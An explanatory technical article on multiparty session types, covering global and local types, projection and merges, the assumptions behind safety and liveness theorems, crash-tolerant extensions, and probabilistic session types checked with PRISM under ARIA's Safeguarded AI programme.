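# Nobuko Yoshida's multiparty session types and the verification of interacting AI agents

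## What are multiparty session types, and how does one protocol become a type for each participant?

Multiparty session types are a theory from programming language research for writing down a communication protocol among several programs and checking each program against its part. Kohei Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced them in 2008, with examples from business software involving buyers, sellers, quotes and delivery dates. Yoshida's group, now at Oxford, has since extended the theory in many directions, including a project on probabilistic behaviour for the UK's Safeguarded AI programme.

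The programs share no memory. Each runs separately, often on its own machine, and can affect another only by sending it a message. Communication is usually asynchronous, so the sender puts a message in a queue and carries on, and the receiver later takes messages out in the order they went in. Some versions of the theory use synchronous communication instead, where the sender waits until the receiver takes the message. Either way, two kinds of mistake are easy to make. A program may get a message that it has no code for, such as a date where it expects a price. Or the programs may deadlock, meaning that none can proceed although at least one has not finished, typically because each is waiting for another to send first.

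In programming, a type describes a piece of a program and limits how the rest of the program may use it. If a variable has the type "integer", the compiler can reject, before the program runs, a line that treats the variable as text. Session types apply the same idea to a conversation. A session is one run of a protocol among a fixed set of participants. A session type lists, in order, the messages a participant sends and receives in that session and the points where someone makes a choice.

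### Two parties, and why pairs are not enough

Honda published the first session types in 1993, and further papers with colleagues followed in 1994 and 1998. All of them dealt with two parties. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008), in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*, give this example of a buyer's type:

```
!string; ?int; ⊕{ ok: !string; ?date; end,  quit: end }
```

An exclamation mark stands for sending and a question mark for receiving. The buyer sends a book title, receives a price, and then chooses (⊕) between two labels. After `ok` it sends an address and receives a delivery date; after `quit` the session is over. To get the seller's type, swap every send with a receive and turn the choice into an offer of both options (&):

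```
?string; !int; &{ ok: ?string; !date; end,  quit: end }
```

This mirroring is called duality, and it makes the two-party theory very simple. One side's type determines the other's, so it describes the whole conversation. To check that two programs fit together, it is enough to check that their types are duals.

Three participants have no such mirror. The obvious thing to try is a two-party type for each pair, and it fails. Take three programs A, B and C, where `C?z` means "receive z from C" and `B!x` means "send x to B":

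```
A = C?z. B!x. end
B = A?x. C!y. end
C = B?y. A!z. end
```

Suppose A sends a message to B, B sends one to C, and C sends one to A. Each pair matches, since one side sends what the other receives. But if each participant waits to receive before it sends, none of them can start. If A sends first instead, the messages go round the ring and everyone finishes. The three pairwise types are the same in both cases, because the type for A and B doesn't record when A communicates with C. Yoshida and Gheri's *A Very Gentle Introduction to Multiparty Session Types* has the same ring with a customer, a travel agency and a hotel. The customer should send its details to the agency, which forwards them to the hotel, which sends a confirmation to the customer. If the customer program waits for the confirmation before it sends the details, it passes all three pairwise checks, but all three parties block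 forever.

The 2008 paper's approach was to write down the whole conversation first and derive each participant's type from it. The idea came from industry. The paper's three authors were invited experts to a working group of the web standards body W3C, which was designing a language for "choreographies" of web services, and its members kept asking for a theory that covered more than two parties. A 67-page version of the twelve-page conference paper, *Multiparty asynchronous session types* (2016), appeared in the *Journal of the ACM*. In January 2018 the original received the Most Influential POPL Paper Award, named after the conference where it first appeared. In the award citation, SIGPLAN, the professional society that gives the prize, identified the introduction of global types as the central idea. It also credited the paper with many applications in programming languages and tools and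 with influence on software contracts, runtime verification and hardware specification.

### Global types and local types

A global type describes the protocol from above. The original version attached a numbered channel to every message; the later and simpler grammar that Yoshida and Gheri teach names only the participants:

```
G ::= p → q : { ℓ1(S1).G1, ..., ℓn(Sn).Gn }  |  μt.G  |  t  |  end
```

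In the first form, participant p picks one of the labels ℓ1 to ℓn and sends q one message with that label. The message carries a value of the matching sort (a number, a text, a truth value), and the protocol continues with the G for that label. The labels must differ, and p and q must be different participants. `μt.G` is a loop. When the protocol reaches `t` inside G, it jumps back to the start of the loop, and at least one message must come before the jump. `end` marks the end of the session.

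Local types have the same shape, seen from one participant:

```
T ::= q⊕{ ℓ1(S1).T1, ..., ℓn(Sn).Tn }  |  p&{ ℓ1(S1).T1, ..., ℓn(Sn).Tn }
      |  μt.T  |  t  |  end
```

With ⊕, the participant chooses a label and sends it to q. With &, it waits for a label from p and must be ready for any of the options. When there is only one label, `q!ℓ(S)` and `p?ℓ(S)` are shorthand for these types.

The standard example since 2008 has two buyers who pool their money for an expensive book. Buyer1 sends Seller the title, Seller quotes a price to both, Buyer1 tells Buyer2 how much it will contribute, and Buyer2 accepts or quits. In the grammar above:

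```
Buyer1 → Seller : title(string).
Seller → Buyer1 : quote(int).
Seller → Buyer2 : quote(int).
Buyer1 → Buyer2 : share(int).
Buyer2 → Seller : { ok.   Buyer2 → Seller : address(string).
                          Seller → Buyer2 : date(date). end,
                    quit. end }
```

Under asynchronous communication, the order of the lines constrains only the order of each participant's own actions, except that a message must be sent before it can be received. The third and fourth messages have different senders, so Buyer1's share may reach Buyer2 before Seller's quote does. Honda and colleagues therefore give Buyer2 two incoming channels, since on a single channel it could mistake the share for the quote. Their theory also includes a check that detects such clashes. In the version without channels, each pair of sender and receiver has a separate queue, which prevents the same mix-up.

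### Projection, worked through

Projection turns the global type into a local type for a given participant. It goes through the global type from the top and applies one of three rules to each message `p → q : {...}`.

- For the sender p, the result is a choice `q⊕{...}` with the same labels, each followed by the projection of its continuation.
- For the receiver q, the result is an offer `p&{...}`, again with the projected continuations.
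- For anyone else, the message disappears. What remains is the projection of the continuations, and if there are several, the merge has to combine them into one type.

A loop projects to a loop if the participant takes part in it and to `end` otherwise.

Start with Buyer1. It sends the first message, receives the second, has no part in the third and sends the fourth. The fifth is a choice between Buyer2 and Seller, so the third rule applies. In the `ok` branch the address and the date also pass Buyer1 by, which leaves `end`, and the `quit` branch is `end` already. The two continuations are the same, and merging them gives `end`. Buyer2 skips the first two messages, receives the next two, and makes the choice. Seller receives the title, sends two quotes, skips the message between the buyers, and must then be ready for either of Buyer2's labels:

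```
T(Buyer1) = Seller!title(string). Seller?quote(int). Buyer2!share(int). end

T(Buyer2) = Seller?quote(int). Buyer1?share(int).
            Seller⊕{ ok.   Seller!address(string). Seller?date(date). end,
                     quit. end }

T(Seller) = Buyer1?title(string). Buyer1!quote(int). Buyer2!quote(int).
            Buyer2&{ ok.   Buyer2?address(string). Buyer2!date(date). end,
                     quit. end }
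```

Apart from channel numbers and message names, the first two types match those Honda and colleagues give for the two buyers. Three programmers can now write the three programs separately, each checking their program only against its own local type. If all three pass, the programs together follow the global type and do not deadlock within the session, under assumptions that need a closer look. The check rejects the earlier circular wait, because projecting the ring gives A the type `B!x. C?z. end`, and a program that receives first does not match it.

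### A choice that one participant cannot see

In the protocol so far Buyer1 promises a share and never pays it. Suppose it should pay Seller, but only if Buyer2 accepts:

```
Buyer2 → Seller : { ok.   Buyer2 → Seller : address(string).
                          Seller → Buyer2 : date(date).
                          Buyer1 → Seller : pay(int). end,
                    quit. end }
```

This is clear as a global description, but projection onto Buyer1 fails. The `ok` branch leaves `Seller!pay(int). end` and the `quit` branch leaves `end`. No single type can stand for both, because Buyer2 tells Seller its decision and nobody tells Buyer1. If Buyer1 always pays, it pays for a book nobody ordered in the `quit` branch; if it never pays, Seller waits forever in the `ok` branch. The failed projection reveals this flaw in the protocol before anyone writes the program.

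The repair is for Buyer2 to inform Buyer1 as well:

```
Buyer2 → Seller : { ok.   Buyer2 → Buyer1 : ok.
                          Buyer2 → Seller : address(string).
                          Seller → Buyer2 : date(date).
                          Buyer1 → Seller : pay(int). end,
                    quit. Buyer2 → Buyer1 : quit. end }
```

Now the branches leave Buyer1 with `Buyer2?ok. Seller!pay(int). end` and `Buyer2?quit. end`. Whether this projects depends on the merge. The 2008 paper has what the later literature calls the plain merge, which accepts only identical continuations. These two differ, so the 2008 rule rejects the repaired protocol too. The full merge, which came a few years later, may combine different incoming labels from the same sender into one offer:

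```
Buyer2&{ ok. Seller!pay(int). end,  quit. end }
```

Buyer1 needs this so that it can wait for Buyer2 and act on whichever label arrives. The full merge can't combine different outgoing labels this way. If a participant would have to send one label in one branch and a different label in the other, the merge is undefined, because the participant learns which branch was chosen only from an incoming label.

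Reordering the messages does not make the protocol projectable under the plain merge. If Buyer2 tells Buyer1 first and Seller second, Seller takes no part in the first message, yet its continuation differs between the two branches. In *What is a Good Projection?*, Masters and Yoshida (2026) consider a smaller protocol in which p sends q one of two labels and q passes the same label on to r. They prove that no global type with this behaviour projects under the plain merge.

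The merge is also easy to get subtly wrong. Masters and Yoshida set out conditions for a correct projection, prove that eight projections from the literature meet them, and show that four others, from four separate papers, are faulty. The faulty ones combine incoming labels in too few cases. Some do it only at the first message, others only when the two sets of labels have nothing in common. Such a merge works when a participant expects m0 in one branch and m1 in the other, but fails if the same message m comes before both, because the label m then has two different continuations. Masters and Yoshida use this to build a protocol that can be projected at the start but not after a single message between two other participants, which breaks the proof that a running program continues to match its type. The full merge avoids this problem by also merging the continuations of a shared label, and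 using it instead of the faulty merges repairs all four papers. The merge in Yoshida and Gheri's tutorial also requires a shared label to have identical continuations. This does no harm in small examples, but it makes the definition the wrong one to use in a tool.

### Protocols that could work and still fail to project

A failed projection may mean that the protocol is broken, as with the unpaid share, or only that the projection is too weak. Li, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata*, trace the weakness to the way classical projection traverses the global type, which makes each local type inherit its structure. Their example is the odd-even protocol. Participant p picks one of two branches and tells q. In the first branch only, q then sends r one `o` message. After that, both branches continue the same way: q sends r further `o` messages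 in pairs, as many pairs as p chooses, and then a closing `b`. Finally, r must tell p which branch p picked. No one tells r the branch, but r can work it out by counting, since an odd number of `o` messages means the first branch and an even number the second. A correct program for r switches between an "odd so far" state and an "even so far" state as messages arrive. The global type has no such switches between its branches, so a projection that copies its structure cannot produce this program.

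Li and colleagues separate constructing a participant's local behaviour from deciding whether the protocol is implementable, two tasks that classical projection combines. To construct the local behaviour, they treat the global type as a finite state machine, a diagram of states connected by arrows for messages. For each participant, they blank the label on every arrow whose message the participant neither sends nor receives. They then apply the standard subset construction, which groups the states that the participant cannot tell apart. Each group becomes one state of the participant's own machine. If the protocol has any implementation, this construction yields one.

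For the second job they check two conditions on the result, roughly one for sending and one for receiving. Sending goes wrong in the first version of the payment protocol. After Buyer1 has announced its share, its group contains both the `ok` branch, where a payment is due, and the end of the `quit` branch, where none is, so Buyer1 cannot send safely. Receiving goes wrong when two messages from different senders can overtake each other and the receiver can identify the branch only by their order. When the conditions fail, the proof supplies a run of the protocol as a counterexample, which is more useful to a designer than a result of "undefined".

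The method is sound and complete, meaning it accepts a protocol exactly when some implementation exists. It also lets a sender choose between different receivers, while the grammar above only allows a choice between labels for one receiver. Deciding whether an implementation exists takes memory polynomial in the size of the global type (PSPACE), whereas the best earlier procedure needed exponential memory and covered fewer protocols. Building the local machines can still take exponential time in bad cases, though the prototype ran about as fast as the classical methods on benchmarks from the literature.

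Stutz and D'Osualdo (2025), in *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols*, extend the approach from global types to protocols that designers write directly as state machines, and the complexity stays in PSPACE. In one of their examples, an arbiter picks p or q as leader, and the winner tells the loser. This protocol is implementable, but it would not be if the loser had to tell the winner, because the loser has no way of finding out that it lost. The approach requires a single participant to make the choice at each branching point. They also found that without this restriction, no algorithm can decide in general whether a protocol is implementable, even for ordinary global types.

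Completeness here is relative to asynchronous communication. Masters and Yoshida give a protocol that the 2023 algorithm rejects but that works with handshakes. p0 sends a message to either q0 or q1 and then one to p1, which must send a message to whichever of q0 and q1 p0 did not choose. With queues, p1 cannot determine which one that is, but with handshakes it doesn't need to, because only the one still waiting can receive the message.

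They also show that the classical route can handle more than the odd-even example suggests. Most classical projections are inductive, meaning that they compare loops as written, while coinductive projections compare what the loops do when unrolled. On a slightly simplified odd-even protocol, the coinductive projection with full merge succeeds and the inductive one fails, but moving the start of the loop, which does not change the protocol's behaviour, makes the inductive one succeed too. The coinductive projection with full merge is the most permissive of the eight but, in their analysis, intractable in the worst case.

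More than 25 programming languages have implementations of multiparty session types. According to Masters and Yoshida, most of the toolkits, including the widely used protocol language Scribble, support only the inductive projection with full merge. When such a tool rejects a protocol, it makes sense to look first for a participant who never learns of a choice. If there is none, rewriting the loops may be enough.

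## What does passing the type check guarantee, and on what assumptions?

After projection, each programmer has a local type and a program to write. Buyer2's type is a quote from Seller, a share from Buyer1, and then a choice: `ok`, followed by an address out and a date in, or `quit`. This program passes the check:

```
price = receive quote from Seller
share = receive share from Buyer1
if price - share <= 50:
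    send ok to Seller
    send address("12 Mill Lane") to Seller
    day = receive date from Seller
else:
    send quit to Seller
```

The checker goes through the program from the top and strikes off the type whatever each line uses up. A send must match a choice (⊕) at the front of the type, with the right recipient, a listed label and a value of the right sort. A receive must match an offer (&), and the program needs code for every label on offer. Both arms of an `if` must fit the same remaining type. The program may stop only when the type has reached `end`. This version fails twice:

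```
price = receive quote from Seller
share = receive share from Buyer1
if price - share <= 50:
    send ok to Seller
    day = receive date from Seller
    send address("12 Mill Lane") to Seller
```

After `ok`, the type requires the program to send an address, but the program waits for a date. Seller would be waiting for the address, so neither could continue. The program also stops without sending `quit` if the book is too expensive.

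Subtyping allows a program to choose among fewer labels than its type lists and to accept more, so a Buyer2 that always quits passes the check. A Buyer2 that agrees to any price and gives a false address also passes, because the check covers labels, sorts and order, but not whether the values make sense.

### From one step to the whole run

Write P for all the programs running side by side, Δ for their local types, and Γ for the ordinary types of their variables. `Γ ⊢ P ▷ Δ` means that P passes the check against Δ, and `P → P′` means that P becomes P′ in one step. The central theorem is subject reduction: a system that passes the check still passes it after any step. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2024), in *Less is More Revisited*, prove a version that, simplified, reads:

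```
If    Γ ⊢ P ▷ Δ,    Δ fits G,    and   P → P′,
then  Γ ⊢ P′ ▷ Δ′,  Δ′ fits G′,  and   G →* G′   for some Δ′ and G′.
```

The types have to change as the session runs, since a quote that has arrived is no longer due. `G →* G′` means that the global type advances by zero or more messages (zero if the step was a local calculation). Defining "fits" turned out to be the hard part.

Communication safety holds because every state the system can reach has a type. In the formal model, a message that its receiver has no code for turns the system into a special term `err`, which has no type, so the system never reaches it. Protocol conformance means that the programs exchange only messages that the global type allows at each point, and that they can carry out at least one allowed message as long as the global type has any left. The second guarantee also gives deadlock freedom, which Honda and colleagues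 call progress.

A projected global type cannot produce a circular wait, in which every local type starts with a receive. Any global type with messages left starts with some `p → q`. Projection puts that send at the front of p's local type and the matching receive at the front of q's, so these two can always communicate. The remaining local types match the rest of the global type, so the same argument applies after each message.

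### Two participants talk while a third waits

Deadlock freedom is a weak promise, because it only requires that something can still move. Scalas and Yoshida (2019), in *Less Is More*, give this set of local types:

```
p = μt. q!m1. t
q = μt. p?m1. t
r = p?m2. end
```

p and q exchange `m1` forever, so the session never deadlocks, but r waits for a message that never comes. Liveness rules this out. It requires that every participant waiting to send or receive eventually does so, provided scheduling is fair: if two participants stay ready to exchange a message, they eventually exchange it. Without that proviso, hardly any protocol with independent parts would be live, since a scheduler could always run one pair and never the other. Fairness does not help r, because p is never ready to send to it.

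A more natural case is their recursive version of the two-buyer protocol. Alice gets a price from the store and proposes a split to Bob. If Bob refuses, Alice may propose another, and the store receives no message until the two agree or Alice gives up. The bargaining can still end at any point, which is all that the 2019 paper's basic definition of liveness requires. But a program for Bob that always refuses also passes the check, because a program may use fewer labels than its type lists. The store can then wait forever. To conclude that the programs are live, Scalas and Yoshida therefore need a stronger condition on the types that takes fair scheduling into account. Types projected from a global type with the standard merges meet this condition.

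### What the theorems assume

Five assumptions lie behind these results, and the book purchase shows what each one does.

- Every participant passes the check. If nobody has checked Seller, it may send a date where the buyers expect a quote, and correct buyers will fail.
- Messages arrive, and in order. If `address` overtakes `ok`, Seller gets a message it has no code for. If the network loses both, Seller waits for a decision while Buyer2 waits for a date.
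- Nobody crashes. If Buyer1 stops before announcing its share, Buyer2 waits for it forever, and Seller waits for Buyer2.
- Local computation finishes. Buyer2 might never finish working out whether it can afford the book. The checker does not catch this: a procedure that only calls itself passes against any type, because it has no send or receive to compare. Scalas and Yoshida require each loop to send or receive before it repeats.
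- Each program plays one participant in one session. Suppose A and B share two sessions. In the first B sends to A, and in the second A sends to B. If A waits for the first message before sending the second, and B waits for the second before sending the first, both block, although neither session has a fault of its own.

The last two assumptions matter for deadlock freedom, liveness and the second half of conformance. Communication safety holds without them, because a program that loops or blocks doesn't send a wrong message.

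The 2008 paper builds the first three assumptions into its model, in which all participants pass the check, queues neither lose nor reorder messages on a channel, and no rule lets a participant crash. Its progress theorem also relies on a similar form of the fifth assumption, since the theorem covers only programs that take part in one session at a time. The 2019 paper states the condition on loops explicitly. These assumptions are not unusual, and Stutz and D'Osualdo also assume reliable channels that preserve order.

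### A gap in the proofs

A proof of subject reduction needs a property of the local types that holds at the start, still holds after every step, and rules out errors. The early proofs used consistency, which extends duality from the two-party theory. It requires that, for each pair of participants, the parts of their local types that concern each other are mirror images. Local types obtained with the plain merge are always consistent. Several later papers switched to the full merge and assumed that this was still true.

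Scalas and Yoshida showed that it does not. Their example is a login protocol, but the repaired payment protocol has the same problem. Buyer1 learns from Buyer2 whether the choice was `ok` or `quit`, then pays Seller after `ok` and sends nothing after `quit`. Between Buyer1 and Seller alone, one branch therefore contains a payment and the other contains nothing. No single two-party type covers both, so the types are inconsistent from the start. The old theorem applies only to consistent types, so it doesn't cover this protocol, even though the protocol works. Scalas and Yoshida list five papers with the flaw, several of which Yoshida co-authored.

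They did not find that programs accepted with the full merge go wrong. Hou and colleagues stress this because later papers had called the projection itself, or even global types in general, unsound. According to Hou and colleagues, the errors were in the published proofs, and the theorem and the projection were correct.

#### Types without a global type

The 2019 paper's solution was to drop the global type. The programmer supplies the local types, or a tool infers them from the programs, and the checker tests a property φ directly on the collection. The weakest φ sufficient for subject reduction is safety. Whenever one participant is ready to send to another that is ready to receive from it, the receiver must accept every label the sender may choose, with values of a suitable sort, and this must remain true after every possible message. Scalas and Yoshida prove subject reduction once, for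 safety, so it also holds for any stronger φ, such as safety together with deadlock freedom.

This approach accepts protocols such as the bargaining one, which no global type can produce under their projection, and it lets the user choose how strong a property to require. Scalas and Yoshida wrote the properties as logical formulas for an existing model checker, a program that explores all the states a system can reach. Each check took about a second on their four example protocols, the largest of which had 442,369 states.

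According to *Top-down = Bottom-up* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2026), checking safety, deadlock freedom or liveness this way is PSPACE-complete when communication is synchronous. With unbounded queues it is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Scalas and Yoshida offer partial workarounds. One is to check liveness as if communication were synchronous, since anything that passes is also live with queues. This check rejects two participants who each send first and then receive, because they deadlock under synchronous communication, even though they work with queues. Another is to show that the queues never hold more than some fixed number of messages, which handles this example.

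Using a global type avoids that problem, but asynchrony brings others. Messages can be left unread in a queue forever, and Chen, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Yoshida (2024), in *On the Preciseness of Subtyping in Session Types*, note that the types must exclude this as well as deadlock. Programmers also like to send a message earlier than the type lists it, to save time. Whether such a reordering is safe is undecidable in general. Ten years earlier the three had written that algorithms for checking this could be "easily designed", and in 2024 they said they had been wrong. Practical tools use checks that may end without an answer.

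#### Repairing the global-type approach

Yoshida and Hou first published the repair in 2024, and Hou and colleagues extended it. They replace consistency with a relation called association, under which Δ fits G if each participant's type in Δ is a subtype of its projection from G. Requiring the types to equal their projections would be too strict. In the payment protocol, suppose Buyer2 has just sent `ok` to Seller. The rest of the global type projects onto Buyer1 as "receive `ok`, then pay", but Buyer1 has received nothing yet, so its own type still accepts both `ok` and `quit`. The two types are no longer equal, but association still holds because a subtype may accept extra labels such as `quit`.

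Hou and colleagues replace consistency with association and prove subject reduction, protocol conformance, deadlock freedom and liveness for the full merge. Their proofs cover synchronous communication, and all the results except subject reduction still require the conditions on loops and single sessions. They also correct the 2019 definition of liveness for programs, which counted a lone program sending to nobody as live.

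This history makes machine-checked proofs worth having. In *Formalising Subject Reduction and Progress for Multiparty Session Processes*, Ekici, Kamegai and Yoshida (2025) used the proof assistant Coq to verify that well-typed synchronous sessions never get stuck. But their proof, like all the other machine-checked proofs with projection that Hou and colleagues survey, uses the plain merge or something stricter. The merge that caused the trouble still had no such proof, and Hou and colleagues list it as future work.

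Tirore, Bengtson and Carbone (2025), the last of whom co-wrote the 2008 paper, found flaws in the original system's proof of subject reduction. Tirore's thesis, *A mechanisation of multiparty session types*, gives a counterexample to the theorem itself. The three restricted the theory and proved the theorem for the remaining part in Coq. Hou and colleagues still class the original proof as correct, which is hard to reconcile with a counterexample. Their own theorem does not depend on that proof, since they use the later grammar without channels and a different proof.

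The choice between checking with and without a global type now looks less important for what each can accept. Pischke and Yoshida prove that, for synchronous communication, both approaches accept exactly the same live sessions. Their algorithm builds a global type from any safe and live collection of local types. Each local type is a subtype of the matching projection, and the projection may omit labels that nobody ever sends. The result requires the most permissive sound subtyping, coinductive projection with full merge, and global types in which no participant still due to act can be bypassed forever. A tool that uses a less general projection to save computation will still reject some live sessions. Checking without a global type keeps one clear advantage, since it can establish safety alone for programs that are not live.

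### Crashes and lost messages

Of the five assumptions, the one about crashes has had the most attention. Barwell, Hou, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures*, let a participant stop at any point and never return. The designer declares which participants are reliable. Wherever someone receives from an unreliable one, the protocol needs an extra branch for a crash. If Buyer1 is unreliable, the purchase might begin like this:

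```
Buyer1 → Seller : { title(string). ...,
                    crash. Seller → Buyer2 : cancel. end }
```

The `crash` label marks what Seller does when it detects that Buyer1 has stopped and left no message to read. Buyer1 never sends it. Seller must then tell Buyer2, which would otherwise wait for a quote. Buyer2 also needs a `crash` branch at the point where it expects Buyer1's share, and could use it to send `quit`. One unreliable participant therefore adds branches in several places, so declaring a few participants reliable keeps the protocol readable.

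The guarantee still assumes that crashes are permanent, that the survivors detect them correctly, that messages between live participants arrive in order, and that the participants declared reliable are in fact reliable. The model doesn't cover a participant that keeps running but sends the wrong messages. As Hou and colleagues point out, the framework also covers only a single session. *Unreliability in Practical Subclasses of Communicating Systems* (2025) extends the same rule from session types to state machines that communicate through queues, requiring a crash branch in every state that receives from an unreliable participant.

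*Fault-Tolerant Multiparty Session Types with Global Escape Loops* (2025) also relaxes the assumption about delivery. The designer gives each communication one of three levels of reliability. At the strongest level, the message cannot get lost. At the middle level, participants may crash, but the network loses nothing. At the weakest level, either side may crash and the network may lose the message, so the protocol continues whether or not it arrived. Announcing a choice needs at least the middle level. If the network lost the announcement, two live participants could carry on in different branches.

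Stutz and D'Osualdo's type system covers programs that interleave sessions, meaning they take part in several at once, and that can hand over their place in a session to another program. They list subject reduction, communication safety and protocol conformance as its guarantees. Freedom from deadlock across sessions takes further analysis of how the sessions depend on one another, and Hou and colleagues cite several systems that provide it.

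## What can be guaranteed when participants behave unpredictably?

The guarantees so far either hold or fail, regardless of how likely a failure is. A type lists the labels a participant may choose but not their probabilities, so liveness has to hold in every run that fair scheduling allows, however improbable. For example, a calculator might fail on one request in five and receive the same request again after each failure. In one possible run, it fails every time and its user waits forever. That run has probability zero, but it makes the session fail the liveness check. Other sessions can deadlock with positive probability, and their designers need to know how often.

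### Two projects for Safeguarded AI

Yoshida and four colleagues planned a theory called ProST, short for probabilistic session types, in a project for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The project, "Probabilistic Protocol Specification for Distributed Autonomous Processes", received £85,000, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI systems that control physical equipment often consist of autonomous components that run side by side and communicate over networks, and these systems are frequently unsafe and unreliable. ProST was meant to address this by ensuring that each component follows its protocol even under uncertain conditions.

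They planned to give the types a precise meaning using probabilistic Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of events and places, which can hold tokens. An event can happen once every place leading into it holds a token, so events in separate parts of the net can happen independently. The project was part of TA1.1, the programme's theory strand, which develops mathematical languages for describing an AI system's environment, the requirements on the system and the proofs that it meets them. ARIA now marks the project as closed.

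The University of Oxford (2025) announced a second project, which Yoshida leads with Dave Parker. It belongs to TA3, originally the programme's strand for applications, and aims to use probabilistic models and the verification tool PRISM to check AI systems that automate business processes. In a joint statement in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI for business*, Yoshida and Parker welcome the programme for making room for "rigorous, formal approaches to AI safety". They say they want to provide quantitative guarantees that support the safe deployment of such systems. In the statement, they take no position on the risks of AI in general.

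ARIA revised the programme in May 2026 and now wants an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and designs, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme's director, Nora Ammann, said in *Safeguarded AI* that AI had progressed faster than expected and that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

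Junge, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the probabilistic theory in November, in *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types*. Yoshida and Parker are among the five authors. The acknowledgements list two ARIA grants without naming the projects. The theory uses Markov decision processes instead of the planned Petri nets, and uses PRISM for model checking, so its methods are at least as close to the business-process project as to ProST.

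### Keeping the odds, forgetting the data

Programs in this theory can branch in two ways. `flip(0.8)` takes one branch with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, while `if` chooses a branch based on data. A local type keeps the probabilities of the flips. It does not track the values of variables, so it represents an `if` as a choice between both outcomes without probabilities, marked Σ.

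Junge and colleagues use the calculator as their running example. A user u sends a number to a server s, which forwards it to a calculator c, and c adds one and returns the result to u. Below 256 the calculator never fails. From 256 upwards it fails with probability 0.2 and reports an error to s, which sends the number again. The local types are:

```
u = μt. s!incr(int). c?res(int). t
s = μt. &{ u?incr(int). c!incr(int). t,
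           c?error(int). c!incr(int). t }
c = μt. s?incr(int). Σ{ u!res(int). t,
                        ⊕{ 0.8: u!res(int). t,
                           0.2: s!error(int). t } }
```

The types replace the test against 256 with Σ but keep the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. They also allow more than the grammar that has one receiver per choice. Here s can wait for whichever of two senders comes first, and the two outcomes of c's flip go to different receivers.

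When a program flips a coin and then behaves differently on each side, the checker has to combine two types into one. Junge and colleagues call this a probabilistic merge, though it has nothing to do with projection. Suppose a server is equally likely to be healthy or degraded:

```
healthy:   ⊕{ 0.9: q!ok. q!hi. end,   0.1: q!err. end }
degraded:  ⊕{ 0.5: q!ok. q!lo. end,   0.5: q!err. end }
combined:  ⊕{ 0.7: q!ok. Σ{ q!hi. end, q!lo. end },   0.3: q!err. end }
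```

The 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5. The combined type does not record which kind of server sent `ok`, so it leaves the choice between `hi` and `lo` open.

Under subtyping, a program may drop options from a Σ, but it must match the probabilities in a ⊕ exactly. This rules out the Bob that refuses every proposal while the store waits. In the probabilistic version, Alice gives up with probability 0.5 in each round, and Bob's type requires it to accept half of the proposals it gets. Each round leads to another with probability 0.25, so with probability 1 the bargaining ends and the store gets its answer.

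Checking the programs directly would be more precise, but no algorithm can do it in general. Junge and colleagues prove this by turning any program for a simple machine with two counters into a session that goes wrong exactly when the machine halts, and whether such a machine halts is undecidable. Checking programs against these types, however, always gives an answer.

### The worst case over all schedulers

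The local types together form a finite Markov decision process, a set of states in which some steps have probabilities and others are open. A scheduler settles the open steps. It decides who moves next and which option of a Σ to take, and it may use the whole history of the session to do so. Once a scheduler is fixed, every step has a probability, and multiplying the steps gives the probability of any finite stretch of a run. Write Δ for the local types. The two guarantees are:

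```
DF(Δ)   = 1 − the highest probability of deadlock under any fair scheduler
Live(Δ) = the lowest probability of a live run under any fair scheduler
```

As before, a fair scheduler cannot delay an available exchange forever. It must also eventually let a participant with a pending choice make it. The scheduler may take any option of a Σ, even the same one every time, because the Σ stands for a test on data that the types leave out, and in the real program that test may always have the same result.

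If the programs M pass the check against Δ, then `DF(Δ) ≤ DF(M)` and `Live(Δ) ≤ Live(M)`, so the values for the types are lower bounds on those for the programs. The proof needs a new form of subject reduction, because a type with averaged probabilities does not fit either outcome of a coin flip alone. The theorem shows that the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, together fit the type.

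Deadlock freedom and liveness are now matters of degree, but a session fails communication safety if a wrong message is possible at all, however unlikely. The lower bounds hold only for sessions that pass. One test case is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and the player may switch. The model represents a losing pick as a label that the host cannot accept, so the tool reports the model as unsafe.

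PRISM does the calculation. Each participant becomes a module with one variable for its position in its type, and a message advances the sender and receiver together. Junge and colleagues prove that every step of the types matches one step of the PRISM model, and vice versa. PRISM cannot impose fairness on only some choices, so their method has to work without imposing it. This is easy for deadlock, since a deadlocked run is finite and every finished finite run counts as fair. For liveness, their tool first finds the states from which a fair scheduler can keep some participant waiting forever. PRISM then computes the highest probability of reaching one of those states.

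### Two examples by hand

In one example, a worker drives a counter up or down and uses its data to decide when to switch direction. Switching down deadlocks the session with probability 0.1, and switching up ends it properly with probability 0.2. The counter can grow without limit, so the programs have infinitely many states, but the types have only a few because they don't include the counter's value.

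Suppose the next switch is down. The worst scheduler forces it. With probability 0.1 the session deadlocks. With probability 0.9 it survives, and the scheduler forces a switch up, which ends the session with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads back to the start. If D is the probability of deadlock:

```
D = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × D
D = 0.1 / 0.28 = 5/14
```

The guarantee is 1 − 5/14 = 9/14, or about 0.64, as in the paper. A scheduler that stopped switching would only lower the risk.

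The first version of the calculator has probability 1 for both deadlock freedom and liveness, since endless failure has probability zero. Junge and colleagues then make it less reliable by splitting the 0.2 probability of failure into three cases. With probability 0.1, the error is still an ordinary one, and the server tries again. With probability 0.05, the error is critical, and the calculator and server both stop, leaving the user waiting. With probability 0.05, the calculator loses its connection, and the server keeps retrying and may or may not reconnect. They also give the server a 0.1 chance, each time it is about to pass on a number, of upgrading the calculator to a mode that never fails.

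For deadlock, the worst scheduler always reconnects, because that gives the critical error another chance. For liveness it lets the server retry forever, so a lost connection is as bad as a critical error. With D for the probability of deadlock and L for the probability that someone waits forever:

```
D = 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.95 × D)     D = 9/29 ≈ 0.31
L = 0.9 × (0.10 + 0.90 × L)     L = 9/19 ≈ 0.474
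```

These agree with PRISM's results, which give guarantees of 0.69 for deadlock freedom and 0.526 for liveness.

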